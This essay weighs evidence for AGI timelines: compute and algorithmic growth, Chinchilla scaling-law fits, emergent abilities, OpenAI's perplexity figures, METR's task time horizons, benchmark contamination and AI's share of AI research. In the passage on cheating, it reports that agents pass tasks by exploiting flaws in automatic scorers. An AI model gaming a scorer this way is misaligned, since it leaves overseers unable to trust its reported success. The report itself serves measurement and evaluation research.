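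If that is right, a single invention from 2017 is counted as new "algorithmic progress" every year because companies keep building bigger models. If compute stopped growing, much of the efficiency gain would stop too. Aschenbrenner multiplied the two as though each would continue without the other. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the conclusion concerns runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch's author also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data. He notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale.

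*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. This figure comes from multiplying annual gains from hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times). The report calls the estimate conservative and stresses that each factor is uncertain. It summarizes the recent past reasonably well, but it is weaker if algorithmic gains depend on the other two factors.

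### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data or training compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential ones for language models in 2020. They found that loss followed a power law over many orders of magnitude, meaning that each tenfold increase in an input cut the loss by the same percentage.

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and a scaling law predicts which will do better. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Companies followed the advice and built very large models, most trained on about 300 billion tokens.

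Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this advice was wrong. After training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, they found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the earlier error to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan's team had measured losses partway through long runs, before the rate had come down, which made short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and used the same amount of compute.

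They described the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The term A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their experimental results. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations.

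With the constants as the paper printed them (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the calculation for a model of Chinchilla's size is:

- size term: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text takes 100 times the compute, an increase that takes almost three years at fivefold growth a year. The size term falls to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, which lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81. The part of the loss above the floor halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12. The lower loss corresponds to choosing among about 6.1 equally likely tokens each time, instead of about 6.9.

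In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked these constants against 240 data points they read off a chart in the original paper. The published constants fit the data poorly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused much of the mismatch. The fitting software had also stopped too early, which the original researchers confirmed. The table shows how much the corrections change the example.

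| Constants | Floor (E) | Loss, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss, ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

All three versions predict a small, steady improvement. But the two teams' estimates of the floor differ by about 0.13, as much as the whole gain from 100 times the compute, so the formula is a poor guide to how much improvement remains. The corrected constants support the practical advice, since they imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, while the original ones imply about 70. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the same chart by another method and also found that model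 size and data should grow together.

Forecasters need the formula to hold beyond the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this by fitting the formula to the smaller of Hoffmann's runs and predicting the larger ones. The formula described the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened. Chinchilla's success shows that extrapolation can work over a moderate distance, but a forecast of AGI has to extrapolate much further.

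### Why the loss does not reveal which abilities appear

The loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that a model can get right only by doing arithmetic. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on that token, and a model that has learned arithmetic has a loss near zero. Learning arithmetic would therefore lower the average by about 0.0002, which is too small to notice on a chart of total loss.

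In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small models. They listed dozens of examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, where scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent. The score can therefore jump even when accuracy per digit improves smoothly. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, most of the jumps disappeared.

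This reply weakens the claim that abilities arrive suddenly, but it only partly restores predictability. A forecaster would need to know in advance which partial skill to measure, how fast it was improving, and how good it had to be to be useful. This is possible for arithmetic, but nobody has a measure that gives partial credit for making a scientific discovery. A nearly right answer may also be useless to the person who asked.

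The best recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which had usually kept its loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he proposed that developers use such figures to set shared limits on AI development. He reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on company code kept out of training. The values are not comparable with those in the example above because the test material is different.

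| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later model, unnamed | about 0.76 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | further abilities, not yet known |

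Pachocki attributes these abilities to progress on this one number, but writes that "it was not at all clear a priori" that they would appear at these values. He expects more abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 and says he doesn't know what they will be. This is strong support, from someone with access to the data, for a regular link between inputs and loss, but he admits just as clearly that the link can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do. Even a forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly would not know whether models had acquired the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked.

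Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the lower loss explains the improvement in mathematics. Many other things at OpenAI improved over the same period, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement, and notes that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft, which had permission to use the same test data, reported 0.819 for its own MAI-2 model, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Others can therefore repeat the measurement, but what it implies about ability is still uncertain.

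Pachocki concedes that the floor is unknown here too. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37 percent of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.5, but 71 percent if it were 0.7, which would leave little to gain.

### What "scaling" has meant since 2024

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In late 2024, the gains from pretraining seemed to be running out. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* that OpenAI's basic models were improving more slowly, and Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collected similar reports about Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025 to general disappointment. GPT-5, released that summer, was the first GPT model to use less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

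Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause. First, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and continuing the old pattern would have tied up perhaps half of them for three months. It also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Second, researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

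One of these was reinforcement learning. Developers give a trained model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks, and have it attempt each one many times. Software checks the results and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. With enough practice, models learn to write out long chains of reasoning, try different approaches and correct mistakes. Developers can then use more computing power when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts.

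Companies can therefore scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation used for each answer, but Hoffmann's formula covers only pretraining. Longer reasoning doesn't lower the perplexity that OpenAI measures, although Pachocki says it greatly increases what models can do. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's chart, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Over most of that time, models got much better at reasoning and programming. Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

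Critics who said in this period that pretraining had stalled were right for a while, but wrong if they concluded that AI had stalled. Proponents can say that progress continued. But if it did so by a route that no 2022 scaling law described, the smooth trend in capability depended on researchers switching methods in time, which is a different kind of regularity and harder to guarantee. Aschenbrenner expected such changes, but they were the part of his forecast that he couldn't quantify.

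The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began falling again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that better pretraining makes "all the other steps much easier", because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes during reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning adds to pretraining rather than replacing it.

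Running AI models to answer queries has also become a large use of chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

### Can the growth continue?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of LLMs, objects that people treat scaling laws as laws of nature. In a talk that R&D World reported, he called them "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", which he said ran out. He cited GPT-5 and Meta's disappointing Llama 4 as signs that scaling laws were running out too. GPT-5 is a poor example because OpenAI trained it with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so it did not test the effect of using more. Marcus's general point is correct, and Genewein and colleagues also mention cases where simple scaling laws break down.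 But Moore's law guided the chip industry for decades before it slowed, so an observed regularity can still support a forecast for the next few years. It gives much less support to a forecast that depends on the regularity lasting until AGI, because nobody knows how far away AGI is.

Another objection is that human writing will run out. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of their work, they also estimated that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At the scaling law's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7×10^28 operations to train, or 54 times Grok 4's total. If training compute grew fivefold a year from mid-2025, it would reach that level in early 2028, within the estimated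 range. Developers who train small models on extra text to make them cheap to run would reach the limit sooner.

Developers can stretch the supply of human text by training on it repeatedly, which works well for about four passes before the benefit fades. They can also have models generate new material. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could learn from their own experience in simulations and in the real world, which might make the transition away from human text fairly smooth. Models already learn this way where software can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. It is less clear what would replace human text in subjects such as history or law, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

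Chips may be a tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, while training compute has grown fivefold. A few companies can outpace the supply only by taking a larger share of it or devoting more of their share to a single run. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the organisation says that the leading companies still have room to expand but may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than nine months are probably not worthwhile. Lengthening runs supplied about a third of past growth, and on the trend they would reach nine months around 2027. (The reported three to four months for Astra would leave more room than that.)

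The cost also grows quickly. If a leading training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and the cost kept rising 3.5 times a year, the equivalent run in 2029 would cost about $43 billion. Anthropic's total spending on computing was running at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold, so the companies are keeping up with the rising cost for now. At those rates, the trend can probably last a few more years, but the case for expecting it to last through the 2030s is much weaker.

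Toby Ord objects that further gains cost too much for what they deliver. In essays published in 2025, he pointed out that, on Kaplan's formula, halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power. From OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, he also concluded that an improvement that took 100 times the computing power at answer time would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford the first large increases because they had started with very little reinforcement learning. Once it makes up a large part of the training budget, each further step is expensive. Longer reasoning instead adds to the cost of every answer.

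One reply is that loss is the wrong measure of what is gained for the cost. Under Hoffmann's formula, nobody can halve the total loss, because it has a floor, but 100 times the compute halves the part above the floor. Pachocki goes further and expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, though he offers no measurement of this. A stronger reply is that the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. Ord could accept this and still expect progress at the frontier to slow, because a fall in the price of existing abilities does not make the next one affordable.

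Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading figure in establishing scaling, thinks scaling is no longer enough. In a November 2025 interview, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which companies could spend money on a known recipe with little risk. He said the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with bigger computers, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people, who need much less practice to learn something well.

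Sutskever still expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, so he is not a sceptic about AGI. But his estimate is a judgement about how soon researchers will find a missing idea. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply over the following year, which shows that pretraining could still improve models more than many people thought in 2025. This doesn't refute him, because OpenAI credits research as well as compute, and a lower loss on the company's own code doesn't test whether a model can learn a new skill from a few examples.

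## Test scores, task length and AI research work as evidence

The argument's third premise is that capability tests track general intelligence. Scores have risen quickly, so the dispute is about how to turn them into a trend and what that trend measures.

### Benchmarks saturate quickly

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions that experts wrote in over 100 fields. Between January and October 2025, the best score rose from about 5 to about 25 percent, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Scores have risen more on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. When Epoch AI released the hardest problems, known as Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had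 solved. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the correction cannot explain so large a rise.

Benchmark scores rise steeply partly because of how people build benchmarks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) points out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam removed questions that the best models of the time could answer. Scores on a benchmark built this way start near zero by design. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which is too short a record to extrapolate over a decade. Progress on one benchmark also tells us little about progress on the next. In an example from Second Thoughts'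 *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve quickly after 2016.

Epoch AI gets a longer record by combining benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and it estimates these levels together from the available scores. Models that never took the same test can then be compared, as long as other models' scores connect the tests. In Epoch's published tables, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves by how well they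 predict data left out of the fit. Three of the four capability measures it examines show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

However, a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index, so nobody can say how many points separate Astra from a competent accountant. The index also measures only what its benchmarks test, so a model can score well while lacking an ability such as long-term memory.

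### How METR measures task length

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

The study began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest took 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a financial testing program run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

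METR then timed paid professionals with about five years' experience as they did the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. METR estimated the time for 21 tasks without usable attempts.

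Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, with software to run its commands and show it the results. An automatic scorer marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. For each model, the fitting procedure finds h, which sets where the curve lies, and β, which sets how steeply it falls. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

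Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve gives it an 80 percent chance of success on a 24-minute task, 50 percent on a two-hour task and 20 percent on a ten-hour task.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon then measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

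### The trend and a working month

The GPT-2 horizon below comes from Kwa and colleagues. Those for GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR. Anthropic developed the Claude models, and OpenAI developed the others.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
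| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but that the doubling time since 2024 was now 89 days. Later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months.

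On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent drop is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the recent pace, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for each task could found companies and make scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings.

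| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 23 months | February 2028 |

Even the latest of these dates is earlier than mid-2029, the central estimate Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. Forecasters who watch these measurements closely have also been too cautious. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that her January predictions for the whole year already felt much too conservative.

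*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts slower growth in time horizons in 2026 or 2027 because of the rising cost of reinforcement learning, which Ord also described. Kwa and colleagues mention that growth could instead speed up. An AGI could do tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and the trend line would have to bend upward at some point to reach it.

The larger problem is how to interpret a 167-hour horizon. Kwa and colleagues say they are forecasting AI's ability to do month-long software tasks, not Ngo's "1-month AGI". Their comparison with a new employee is also weak, because a new employee spends the first month learning how a particular workplace operates, while METR chooses tasks that don't need such background. A model could finish a self-contained 167-hour project without being able to pick up what an employee learns in that time.

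### The scale runs out at 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need some tasks it usually completes and some it usually fails. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the larger set contains 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, five machine-learning projects and 66 software actions that take under a minute. Few of these are too long for the newest models to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and the confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR staff, including David Rein, warned people not to read much into such a noisy estimate.

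Cheating makes this worse. An agent can pass by exploiting a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them. In June 2026 METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It considered neither figure robust. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, a larger gap than the one between 16 hours and a working month. With so few long tasks, rescoring a handful of runs can move the midpoint of the curve far past the longest task in the set.

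People who extend METR's trend in task length leave out the models with the longest time horizons. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), for example, projects the trend to tasks that take a month or even a working year of 2,000 hours, using only models with horizons of up to 16 hours. Its uncertainty ranges account for which models are in the sample but not for the limits of METR's tasks, so the true uncertainty is wider.

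METR tried to lengthen the scale in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

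Longer tasks take more human time to calibrate. Four people attempting one 167-hour task would need 668 hours in total, about a quarter of all the human time in the original study. METR can ask experts to estimate the time instead, but then the measurements for the longest tasks depend on estimates nobody has checked.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's problems but thought the study had "a flawed premise". In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objected to measuring a problem's difficulty by the time a person needs to solve it. Different tasks are hard for people and for machines. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord gives the example of simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and AI systems do not, while other tasks would take a person extremely long and an AI very little time.

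This objection is sound across all human work, but within METR's tasks, how long a task takes humans predicts quite well how hard it is for models. Kwa and colleagues found that human completion time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in models' average success rates, and that tasks hard for one model tended to be hard for the others.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with task length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. Growth in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

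This makes the chart's rise from GPT-4's 4-minute horizon to o1's 40 minutes look less impressive, because the two models lie at either end of the flat stretch. The growth that followed, from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, is unaffected because it took place above that stretch, where a doubling does mean a fairly constant increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

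In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the people METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample". Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the newer tasks have no valid human times, only an expert's estimate. But an error that made every task look twice as long as it is would double every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how much such errors could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should relative to the easy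 ones and change the measured doubling time.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A model can score well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and Sarma and colleagues say it has turned up in many widely used benchmarks. A badly written test can also mark right answers wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for programming ability, has both faults. It gives models real problems from public software projects and uses hidden tests to check whether their fixes work. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of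 the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could lose up to 16 points for correct work unless it remembered the expected fixes. In September Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

The audit further weakens the support that SWE-bench Verified gives to the time-horizon result. Kwa and colleagues had used the benchmark to check that result and found exponential growth there too, with a doubling time of about 70 days, but they suspected that the benchmark's estimates of human time exaggerated the speed.

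Contamination cannot explain the whole rise in scores. METR keeps most of its tasks private, which makes it harder for a model to have seen the answers. The open mathematical problems that AI models solved in the autumn of 2026 had no known solutions to leak. Faulty tests lower scores. These flaws mainly make comparisons between models less reliable. If two models score 80 and 85 percent on a flawed benchmark, the one that scored 80 may be better at engineering.

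### Success half the time

An employee who failed half of all assignments would not keep the job. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the horizon at 80 percent success, which was four to six times shorter. For a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, that means about three or four hours.

The time horizon would be much shorter at the reliability many jobs require. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's curve implies that the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it, or five minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The half-life in Ord's title gives a different estimate. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, and the same model's 99% horizon is about 14 minutes. Both figures are estimates rather than measurements. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure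 99% reliability, and a few broken ones would spoil the result.

METR argues that reliability is improving at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon, so tasks that models can complete half the time, they can complete 80% of the time a year or two later. An agent can also try again when a program can check the result. This is a good answer for much of programming, but it helps less with a legal opinion, where the reader may not find out what was wrong.

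### Tidy tasks and ordinary jobs

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions, automatic scoring and no other people to deal with, and mistakes along the way seldom do much harm. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on tidy and messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau.

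Those messier tasks still had automatic scorers. METR has since reported that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. According to the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check an answer, so companies can most easily train the same skills that METR can most easily measure.

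How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues from METR's own software, they found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor two hours could therefore take 7 to 24 minutes for the maintainer who would normally do it.

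Software may also be an unusually favourable field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Using rougher data, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This is better evidence for a general trend in AI than for a single AGI date, because the slowest field could be many doublings behind.

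Language models have scored well before without being of much practical use. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 they beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why economic effects can lag behind scores. Developers sometimes improve benchmark results in ways that don't carry over to real applications, and people need time to fit new tools into their work. The first would mean that the scores exaggerate ability, but the second could be true even if the scores are accurate. It is hard to tell from data on the whole economy which reason explains a lag. AI companies are a better place to look, because their staff get the newest models first and know how to use them.

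### Can AI do AI research?

Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean an automated AI researcher, so the share of AI research work done by AI is the most direct evidence available for his version of the argument. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026. According to its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The increase is striking, but nobody outside the company can tell how much Claude does when it "leads" a task.

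OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

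These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend, although the horizons are much shorter. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. These estimates are crude because each curve rests on two points, and the 80% horizons are far below the 2.8 to 5.7 hours that the points cover.

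In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' fuller data. He estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He compares these with predictions from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The predictions are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. The difference between contractors and insiders explains a factor of 5 to 18, so part of the gap remains unexplained even at the top of that range. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's line would predict.

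On METR's tasks, agents became more reliable as quickly as they became able to complete longer tasks. At OpenAI, agents now succeed about half the time on much longer work than in March, but they have hardly become more reliable on short tasks. This is a serious problem for using METR's chart to predict when research will be automated. However, the OpenAI evidence consists of one company's estimates over a few months, and people may be giving agents harder work as they come to trust them.

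Completing assigned tasks is also only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way. Two cases are weak evidence, and companies have released stronger models since. But the failure fits METR's finding about AI-designed tests, because the agents could build an experiment but lacked the judgement to produce research that experts would accept.

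### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Research could speed up even if AI never did a whole project alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether it has. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The main evidence was an index that Anthropic builds from test results, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast. As Thomas explains in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, the yearly gain on a set of measurable tasks has nearly doubled. That doesn't mean that each team works twice as fast, or that ill-defined work has sped up as much.

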